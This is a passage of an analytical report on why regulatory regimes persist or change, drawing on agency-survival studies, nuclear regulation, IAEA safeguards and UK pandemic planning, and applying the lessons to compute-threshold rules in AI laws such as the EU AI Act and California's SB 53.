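Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested the view, which they trace to Downs, that a bureau is most at risk when it is new and gets steadily safer. Their alternative starts with a politician who has created an agency and doesn't know how good it is. The politician learns mainly from rare events such as scandals and failures, and closing the agency is costly and nearly irreversible. The running score is

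S(t) = z₀ + Z(t) − λt

where z₀ is a starting value, Z(t) is the total loss that the agency has caused by time t, and λ is the yearly loss from an average agency. The politician closes the agency when the score passes a barrier. The barrier is higher than the cost of closure, because there is some value in waiting for more information.

Suppose that z₀ is 0, an average agency causes a loss of 2 a year, closure costs 6, and the barrier is 8. An agency that causes a loss of 15 in three years scores 15 − 6 = 9, so the politician closes it. One that causes a loss of 7 in the same period scores 1 and survives. Few agencies can build up a bad enough record in their first year, and after many years most of the bad ones have been closed. The risk of closure should therefore start low, rise to a peak and then fall.

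Carpenter and Lewis studied 398 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding those meant to be temporary. Politicians had terminated 227 of them, or 57%, by the end of 1997. The risk of termination peaked about five years after an agency's creation and then declined unevenly. It was higher when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and lower when the budget deficit was large, presumably because closing an agency costs money in the short run. The early rise in risk is less certain than the later decline, because in their most flexible model the difference between the first and fifth years is significant only at the 10% level.

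Downs was roughly right about old agencies, and probably wrong that the newest ones face the greatest risk. The early upheaval in AI regulation may not be peculiar to AI, since new agencies in general seem most at risk in their first several years. This is only an analogy, because Carpenter and Lewis counted agencies, while several of the AI cases are laws.

In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) studied changes of mission at 142 US federal independent agencies that existed between 1933 and 2011. They read the official manual in which each agency describes its purposes, and counted a change of mission whenever an agency added or removed a purpose. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, and thirteen changed it at least twenty times. By the end of 2011, 74 of the 142 had ceased to exist.

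Boin and colleagues then estimated how a change affected the risk of termination in a given year. Changing the mission had no significant effect overall. Leaving it alone had none either, so the results do not support the advice, common among some organisation theorists, that it is safer to stand still. What mattered was the timing relative to Congress:

| When the agency changed its mission | Risk of termination, compared with 1 |
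|---|---|
| One year before Congress legislated on it | 7.43 |
| Two years before | 4.06 |
| Two years after | 0.12 |

One interpretation is that agencies do best when they wait for instructions, because an agency that rewrites its mission without being asked attracts political attention and may appear to be in trouble.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Changes in the year before a law make up about 1% of the 4,885 yearly observations, or roughly 50 cases, and the standard error implies a plausible range from about 3 to 17 for the figure of 7.43. The definition of a proactive change is a bigger problem, because it includes only changes followed by legislation. An agency that adapted so well that Congress left it alone would not appear in that category. Some agencies may also have rewritten their missions because they already knew that Congress was unhappy with them, in which case the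 political trouble caused both the new mission and the termination. Boin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure political support and that a mission statement may not reflect what an agency does.

Neither study measures whether an agency protected anyone. A regulator could survive for eighty years while watching for the wrong danger, and an effective one could disappear in a merger. Neither sample includes the FBI. It is older than the agencies Carpenter and Lewis studied, and Boin and colleagues excluded Justice Department bureaus.

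Even so, the result about timing gives a regulator's director a sensible reason not to broaden the agency's mission on their own. Carpenter and Lewis describe how Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, officially to save money, though many Republicans resented the office's expansion beyond its original charter into areas such as health care. To an outsider, a director's caution about broadening the mission would look the same as attachment to it.

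### How institutions change

Some political scientists think the contrast between persistence and change is too sharp. Kathleen Thelen, working with Wolfgang Streeck and later with James Mahoney, described several ways institutions change gradually while appearing stable. *Layering* means adding new rules or tasks to old ones. *Drift* happens when the rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world has changed. *Conversion* means using existing rules for a new purpose, as American courts did when they applied the Sherman Act of 1890, a law against business monopolies, to striking trade unions.

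These terms fit the earlier cases quite well. The FBI's 7,000 criminal investigators and 4,000 additional national security agents are a clear example of layering. The Audio Home Recording Act drifted once MP3 players arrived. Conversion may matter most for AI, because the older bodies that now govern it must adapt powers that legislators wrote for other purposes. Looking only for repealed laws and abolished agencies would miss all of these changes.

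In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy stays stable for long periods while a small group of specialists controls an issue and the public accepts their description of it. Change comes in bursts, when opponents persuade the public to accept a new description or take the issue to a different committee, court or level of government. They call this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*. Pesticides, for example, were seen as a symbol of progress after the Second World War but as a threat to health and wildlife by the 1960s, and nuclear power went through a similar reversal. An agency that ignored warnings for a decade and then reorganised within months of a disaster would fit this theory.

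The FBI's recent history is closer to this picture. *FBI reassigns nearly one-quarter of agents to help ICE* (Axios, October 2025) reported that almost a quarter of agents were working on immigration enforcement. According to the Daily Herald, that count included only agents who spent at least half their time on it, and the FBI had taken them from work on cybercrime, drugs, terrorism and counterintelligence. The Intercept (2026) reported that 6,500 staff spent at least an hour a day on immigration matters in September 2025. Before January 2025, only 279 agents had immigration cases, according to The New Republic.

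So no lock-in prevented a determined president and director from redirecting a large agency within nine months. The new task may also have been easy for the FBI to accept. Agents have always found and arrested people, whereas the reforms after 2001 asked them to share power with analysts and prevent crimes. Wilson's theory implies more resistance to those reforms than to the new task.

The FBI changed its priorities quickly, but its attention was no better balanced as a result. Shortly after September 11, its director told field offices that "the FBI has just one set of priorities: Stop the next attack." In 2025, new leaders put immigration and violent crime first, then had to move some agents back to counterterrorism after the United States bombed Iran that summer. Lucas (2026) reported in *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* that by October 2026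 the work of catching foreign spies was short of staff.

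## Regulators and treaties that prepared for the wrong danger

The FBI named terrorism its top priority three years before the September 11 attacks, so it had recognised the danger but had difficulty acting on it. Other regimes fail earlier, because officials write the rules and plans around the wrong event. Official inquiries and treaty documents show this happening in American nuclear regulation, international nuclear safeguards and British pandemic planning. People remember these cases because they went badly, which limits what we can conclude from them.

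### Nuclear regulation before Three Mile Island

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so it must stay covered with water. In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes through a break and the fuel can overheat. When American regulators licensed a plant, they concentrated on the most dramatic case, in which the largest pipe suddenly snaps, and assumed that a plant that could survive this could also cope with smaller leaks. This was a reasonable engineering rule, but it drew attention away from the operators. Designers rely on automatic equipment for a large break because operators have no time to respond, but a small leak can develop over hours, and the outcome depends on what the operators do.

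The evidence against this theory came from the regulators' own research. The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw nuclear power until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in 1975, had commissioned the Reactor Safety Study to estimate how likely different accidents were. The study appeared in draft in 1974 and in final form in 1975. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, it showed that small breaks were much more likely than the large ones used in licensing and could have the same consequences. By 1979 American plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation (ten reactors running for a year make ten reactor-years). The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that regulators should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within that time.

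The absence of such an accident before 1979 was therefore weak evidence of safety. If the expected number in 400 reactor-years is one, the chance of none is still e⁻¹, or about 37%.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, as one later did at Three Mile Island. Pressure fell while the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling system. The operators, apparently trusting the water level, interfered with the emergency water supply. No serious harm followed, because the plant was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the fuel. An NRC official pointed out the risk of this operator error in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee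 Valley Authority sent a similar analysis to the NRC and its safety advisers. Nobody passed the warnings on to the companies that ran the plants.

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators, who believed the valve was shut and worried about having too much water, cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The valve leaked for over two hours, and the cladding around 90% of the fuel rods failed. The commission found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the water running. The NRC's focus on large breaks had also misled it about hydrogen. During licensing it had agreed that hydrogen would not build up significantly for weeks after a large break, but the small break at Three Mile Island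 produced enough for a burn or explosion within ten hours.

President Carter appointed the 12-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island two weeks later. In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny (1979), described the original fault as "extremely small and unimportant". After six months the commission called for fundamental changes, above all in the NRC's attitudes. In May 1980, about six years after the draft study and less than three years after Davis-Besse, the NRC issued an action plan that covered operator training, control rooms and small breaks.

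The NRC had the evidence and the power to act on it. Why it didn't act is less clear. It had a respectable reason to be wary of the Reactor Safety Study. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. But the same panel thought the NRC was neglecting small breaks and human error. And doubts about the statistics didn't justify failing to share the lesson of Davis-Besse with other operators, who needed only a clear instruction.

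### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq's hidden programme

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. The inspections were designed around the theory that a government would make a bomb by diverting plutonium or enriched uranium from its civil nuclear industry. Each state declared its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compared the declarations with their own measurements. The two could match even if the state was running a secret weapons program with undeclared material at undeclared sites.

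In June 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, Roger Richter, who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, warned a US Senate committee that inspections could not reliably detect secret plutonium production there. His warning covered only undeclared work at a known reactor, but Iraq went on to use hidden sites as well. The IAEA received little information that would have alerted it to such sites, because inspectors depended mainly on what governments told them.

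After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Annual inspections of the country's declared facilities had almost entirely missed it (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The IAEA later pointed out that Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The failure therefore lay in how the system worked as well as in the Iraqi government's dishonesty.

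The old theory was partly right, though. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting, hoping to make a single bomb quickly, but the war stopped it. After years of work on a route that the safeguards did not cover, Iraq had turned to the one their designers feared. Abandoning the IAEA's audits to hunt for secret sites would also have been a mistake.

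Pressure for reform grew further when the IAEA had trouble verifying North Korea's first declaration and when South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and joined the treaty. The IAEA began a reform in 1993 and called it Programme 93+2 because officials hoped to finish it in two years. Lu (2015) explains in *The IAEA Strengthened International Safeguards Systems* that officials split the proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained measures the IAEA could take under its existing powers, such as collecting environmental samples at sites inspectors already visited. Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority.

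That part took longer, and the IAEA's governing board was still consulting on it in December 1995. Officials were also promising then that the new measures would add nothing to costs after an initial rise, according to the IAEA. A committee that included some 70 states negotiated the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mining, equipment manufacture and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit places outside the usual sites, in most cases at 24 hours' notice. With these changes, inspectors could now look for inconsistencies between a state's declarations and everything else they knew about it.

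The board could not impose this. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains that the protocol is an addition to a state's existing safeguards agreement, not a treaty in its own right. Each agreement is a contract between the IAEA and one state (or, in Europe, a group of states), so the board could approve a model text but could not rewrite the agreements themselves. Accepting the protocol is voluntary, and enforcing it is up to the participating states, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran and the Additional Protocol* (2015). By October 2017, twenty years later, 148 countries had signed a protocol and 129 protocols were in force, according to the Congressional Research Service.

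A government hiding a weapons programme has the least reason to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol, although refusing may attract suspicion. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol until 2006 without ratifying it. It applied the protocol again from 2016, under its nuclear deal with the major powers, and stopped in 2021.

The answers to the four questions therefore differ from those for the NRC. Before 1991 there was a general warning but little specific evidence of Iraq's hidden sites, and that evidence seldom reached inspectors. The IAEA had some authority to look further through "special inspections", which it had not used at undeclared sites, but it lacked most of the powers it would need. It acted once the evidence was undeniable. Its earlier failure looks much more like the result of too little information and authority than of officials clinging to a familiar mission.

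### British pandemic planning and influenza

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, government risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. Officials planned for each type of risk with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and influenza was the only disease whose scenario reached pandemic scale. The 2019 assessment put deaths at 820,000 for influenza and 200 for a new infectious disease other than influenza.

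The low estimate of 200 deaths came from the outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that health authorities contained in 2003. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had described an event like SARS as likely, but warned that nobody could yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Officials then planned as though those unknown risks were small.

The government's 2011 strategy, which was meant to be adaptable to other diseases, also assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread regardless of the response. Officials aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks and gave little thought to preventing them.

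The first warning came in June 2003, when an exercise officials held after the UK's first SARS case showed the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, border checks and protective equipment. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that tracing and isolation had controlled SARS abroad without a vaccine, an effective treatment or a rapid test. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people the year before. They drew up 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, but the Department of Health never assigned them to anyone. It later paused a study of East Asian quarantine to save staff time.

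The evidence reached the responsible department, which had organised some of it, but did not spread much further. The association that represents local councils learned of Exercise Alice only in 2022, although councils would have to carry out much of any response. Ministers and officials could have changed the strategy at any time without a new law, because it was a policy document. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessments, told the inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had.

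Experts across the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. She faults the government for excluding almost everything else. But Britain was also poorly prepared for influenza itself, which an excessive focus on influenza can't explain. Exercise Cygnus, an influenza pandemic simulation involving more than 950 people in October 2016, showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The board that ministers set up in response did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

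Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that failing to plan for prevention was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. He had an interest in saying so, because he had been responsible for the strategy for eighteen months and could present the error as a doctrine he had inherited. But his argument is plausible, since a good plan for tracing and isolating people with influenza might have been quite useful against a coronavirus.

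The government virtually abandoned its 2011 strategy in 2020 and improvised a lockdown. By June 2023 the official count of UK deaths involving Covid-19 had passed 225,000. Officials added more general pandemic scenarios to the national risk assessment in 2022, but did not replace the strategy until March 2026. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* announces new testing and tracing services and a draft bill of emergency powers for a range of pathogens. In the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), ministers commit to preparing for five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, touch, blood or sexual contact, and insects or other carriers. For its national exercise in autumn 2025, the government deliberately chose a scenario unlike recent pandemics.

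This appears to be a real change of theory. The UK Health Security Agency's first risk assessment, published in June 2026, still ranks respiratory infections as the greatest threat, but the agency now covers seven categories of hazard, including extreme heat (Xinhua, *Pandemic respiratory infections remain greatest threat to UK health security*, 2026). It is less certain that money and staff will follow. The Faculty of Public Health (FPH, 2026) welcomed the strategy but asked for clearer governance and a workforce that the government would sustain.

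### How long the changes took

| Regime | First warning | Event that forced change | New rules or strategy | Years from warning to change | Years from event to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear regulation | 1974 | 1979 | 1980 | 6 | 1 |
| Nuclear safeguards | 1981 | 1991 | 1997 | 16 | 6 |
| UK pandemic planning | 2003 | 2020 | 2026 | 23 | 6 |

The dates of the first warnings are debatable. If the count starts with Davis-Besse, the discovery of Iraq's programme and Exercise Alice, the delays shrink to about three, six and ten years. There is nearly always an earlier warning, so anyone who wants to show that regulators are slow can choose one that makes the delay longer.

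The last column is firmer and has a fairly simple explanation. The NRC could give orders to the companies it licensed, so it moved within about a year. The IAEA needed dozens of states to agree on a text and then had to persuade each one to accept it. British ministers needed nobody's permission, but a new strategy waited for a public inquiry, a government response and a national exercise. A regime's legal form and the number of people who must consent to a change may therefore matter as much as how firmly officials believe in its founding theory.

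An event short of catastrophe can show that a regulator's theory of risk is incomplete. Less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped at Three Mile Island, while about 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system. Iraq never finished a nuclear bomb. Both cases still embarrassed the regulators in public and left no room to argue that the old theory was complete.

### The problem of choosing failures

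All three cases have the same selection problem as the study of the FBI before September 11, because they entered the record only after something went wrong. To see how misleading this can be, suppose regulators receive 1,000 warnings about dangers outside their founding theories, and 50 are correct. The regulators act on 30 of the correct warnings and ignore the other 20, each of which leads to a disaster and an official inquiry. They also ignore 855 of the 950 false warnings.

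Suppose regulators acted on 60% of the correct warnings they received, and that of the 875 warnings they ignored, 20, or about 2%, turned out to matter. Every inquiry would still find that officials had ignored a correct warning, so a person who read only inquiries would conclude that regulators never listen. The true numbers could be much worse, but we can't learn them from inquiries, because nobody investigates a warning that came to nothing.

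Hallett also warns that preparing for an outbreak that never comes can cost more than the disease would have, and that officials who raise the alarm too often lose the public's confidence. She agrees with two of her expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19.

Some regulators do change course without an accident forcing them to. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict safety rules for the genetic engineering research it funded, on the theory that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Scientists then tested that theory. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found that they were far less infectious than the virus itself, if they infected the mice at all. The NIH relaxed its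 rules in stages from the late 1970s, and in the 1980s its advisory committee took up a different question, the safety of gene therapy in people.

This was probably an easy case, since the scientists who had to follow the rules wanted them relaxed. A regulator that wants to impose new duties because of a new danger faces opposition from the people who would bear them. Still, the NIH paid for experiments that could have shown its founding theory to be wrong, which the NRC and the British health department did not do. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, have also tightened their rules repeatedly in response to new science.

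In a smaller example from the British case, officials used an exercise about one danger to prepare for another. In March 2015 health officials tested whether English hospitals could handle several Ebola patients at once, and found serious problems. Shortly afterwards NHS England set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, mainly because of airborne ones such as SARS, MERS and avian influenza. Hallett calls the programme a notable success for small outbreaks, but it provided only four new treatment centres with two beds each. The programme also owed something to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people.

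The British health system adapted in 2015 and ignored Exercise Alice a year later. Its founding theory was the same both times, so the theory alone cannot explain why the results differed. Cost might, since eight beds are much cheaper than a national testing system. The inquiries also cannot show that a broader plan would have worked, because they describe only what happened under the narrow ones. South Korea and Taiwan did much better at first against Covid-19, but their plans were also shaped by the last danger they had met, which in both cases was a recent coronavirus outbreak that happened to resemble the next one.

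A better test would start with the warnings and follow all of them, including those that proved false. Hallett's recommendations would make this easier. She wants governments to publish the findings of every emergency exercise within three months and an action plan within six, and to keep them all in one archive. Researchers could then count how many warnings officials acted on before anyone knew which would matter.

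## Rules triggered by the scale of training

Legislators in Europe and several American states have written AI laws around the largest training runs, much as American nuclear regulators before Three Mile Island paid most attention to breaks in the largest pipes. The usual trigger is a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26, and 100,000 such chips running at full speed would take about twelve days.

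### Why lawmakers chose compute

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual rationale for basing rules on compute. Officials can detect it because large training runs need buildings full of machines that draw a lot of power. They can also count it, and they can restrict it through export controls on advanced chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to track.

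Compute also has two practical advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but can't test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. And because the largest runs are so expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and almost all companies.

The theory behind the thresholds has two parts. The first is that more compute produces more capable models. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Its predictions improve fairly smoothly as developers add compute, and models that predict better are usually better at programming, science questions and much else. The second is that more capable models are more dangerous, because the skills that help a chemist or security engineer also help a poisoner or hacker.

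The first link had good support when legislators adopted it. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that relationship on two benchmarks, but also found that newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute.

The researcher Sara Hooker has argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. A model with strong safeguards, available only through its developer's website, may be safer than a less capable one that anyone can download and modify.

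### The thresholds in law

| Law | Compute trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes systemic risk | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Reporting above 10^26, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26, with the heaviest duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
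| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Signed, takes effect in 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the training-compute threshold must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, so officials there cannot apply the rules to a smaller model without new legislation.

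The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

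The 10^26 threshold has remained in use after the end of the order that made it prominent. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a Californian bill that used the threshold, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same number. He may have thought that a crude trigger does less harm in a law that mostly requires disclosure. The number may also have become the one everyone expected, which would be a mild case of the adaptive expectations that help create path dependence.

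Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own reports of compute and had no independent technical means of verifying them. Software that examines power use and network traffic has recognised AI training in data centres with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against a developer trying to disguise a training run.

### Gains that a compute threshold can miss

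After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. This method has become a major source of progress. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates a 90% acceleration in the group's capability index to April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

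Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that help to separate the two stages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared models' *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning, with their scores on an index of capability tests. The figures for four OpenAI models appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

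| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equal after pretraining, but o3 ended up scoring 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than either model but still scored 12 points below o3. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports the same pattern for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Testers did not use the same settings for every model, so small differences in score may mean little, but a 22-point gap is hard to dismiss.

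Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and California's law counts the operations spent on it and on later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act likewise counts compute used to improve a model before release. These figures therefore don't show that reinforcement learning escapes a compute threshold. If o3 needed far more total compute than GPT-4o, the difference would count toward a threshold, even though it doesn't appear in pretraining loss.

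Kaplan's other disclosure is more damaging to the thresholds. He wrote that Anthropic used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reader replied that the company's largest models probably did exceed 10^26, which is consistent with Kaplan's "most".

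SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some of the most capable models of 2026 therefore fell outside this requirement, although a company can still publish a report voluntarily. The EU's lower threshold may well cover them, but this is uncertain because Kaplan said that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 operations without saying how much less.

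Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by using more compute when it runs, a practice known as *inference scaling*. The model might write a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations without this extra compute might take only 10^24 with it. No compute threshold counts inference operations, and Ansari found no mention of inference in the EU's rules, the revoked American order or the emerging British code.

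Developers can also reuse earlier work by fine-tuning someone else's model, combining parts of existing models, or enlarging a trained model without starting again. With distillation, they can train a model on the outputs of one that another company paid to train at enormous scale. The European Commission's guidelines address some of this by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, but many useful modifications need much less.

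All this evidence is about capability, and nobody has shown that models below a threshold cause more severe harm than those above it. In the incident that came closest to the theory behind California's rules, the break-in at Hugging Face, the models belonged to one of the largest developers. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So the scale theory still seems roughly right about which companies will reach a dangerous capability first, but it is much less reliable about which models will have that capability a year or two later.

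### How quickly a threshold ages

*Algorithmic efficiency* improves when researchers find ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many tests into a single scale to compare models with no tests in common. They estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, after t years it will need

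C(t) = C / g^t

Setting C at 10^26 and g at 6, the requirement falls to 10^25 when 6^t = 10. That gives t = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. The result is sensitive to the rate:

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for the requirement to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Requirement after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
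| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The bottom row comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, about how fast later developers match a capability that someone else has already reached. A commenter objected that the result depends on including models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. The commenter expected that excluding them would give an answer close to earlier estimates. The sixfold figure therefore seems a better basis for policy, although the compute needed to match an unusually wasteful model does fall very quickly.

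The table may be too pessimistic. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient. If much of the sixfold gain comes from such techniques, a developer with a tenth of the compute will take longer than 15 months to catch up.

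At the full sixfold rate, about 15 months of progress separate the EU's threshold from California's, or somewhat more given Davidson's point. At that rate, a model trained today with compute just under California's threshold could have abilities that required ten times as much in September 2025, when the governor signed SB 53.

### Too many models above the line

A threshold can also become too broad. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with more new models each year than the last. Most would be well behind the frontier by then, and the rule would begin to cover ordinary commercial developers that lawmakers had meant to leave alone.

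Epoch AI similarly concluded from its projections that regulators would have to oversee many models or raise the threshold over time. It also warned that its counts were probably too low for thresholds far below the frontier, because developers publish less about smaller models. But if outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train leading models, as Kaplan says they did for Claude, forecasts based on those estimates may be too high.

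In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal safety bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because its 10^25 threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley." *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduced his post. His objection is partly about how many companies the threshold will cover in a few years, which is a fair question about any fixed threshold.

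One solution is a relative threshold, such as one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that this would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies rarely disclose. Older models would also no longer be covered as the largest runs grew, even if they were still dangerous.

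Two sensible aims therefore require moving the threshold in opposite directions. To track a fixed capability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years if efficiency improves sixfold a year. To cover only the frontier, where nobody knows what new abilities will appear, it would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^27 in the same period if the largest runs keep doubling every six months. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of almost 600.

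Officials who revise a threshold have to decide which of these dangers it represents, and the laws do not make this clear. Raising the EU's threshold would reduce paperwork and keep the rule focused on frontier models, but it would also exempt models that have passed whatever capability level the original number was meant to mark.

### The threshold as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use a threshold only to identify models that need a closer look. Crossing it might oblige a developer to notify the authorities and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They also want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures as the technology and the market change.

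Medical screening works similarly. A cheap test selects people for a better one, and doctors don't prescribe treatment on the first result alone. On this view, most of the evidence that compute predicts danger badly is irrelevant, because nobody should be using compute to predict danger. Heim and Koessler thought governments already largely used thresholds as a first screen, and the EU's rebuttable presumption fits that description quite well.

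The defence of the threshold as a first filter is stronger for false alarms than for missed cases. A developer whose harmless model is flagged loses some time on notification and testing, but a dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches the second stage, so nobody corrects the mistake. Screening can therefore tolerate many false alarms but very few missed cases, and efficiency gains, reuse of other models and inference scaling all tend to increase missed cases.

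Heim and Koessler propose to address this by updating the threshold and supplementing it. The European Commission can do both, at least in principle, because it can designate a model below the threshold. California's officials cannot, because only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that companies should track how well their models predict text and use the result to set shared safety standards. The limits he proposed are voluntary, but the measure could become the basis of law, as compute did.

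At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, or piece of text. Pretraining loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to about 50%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

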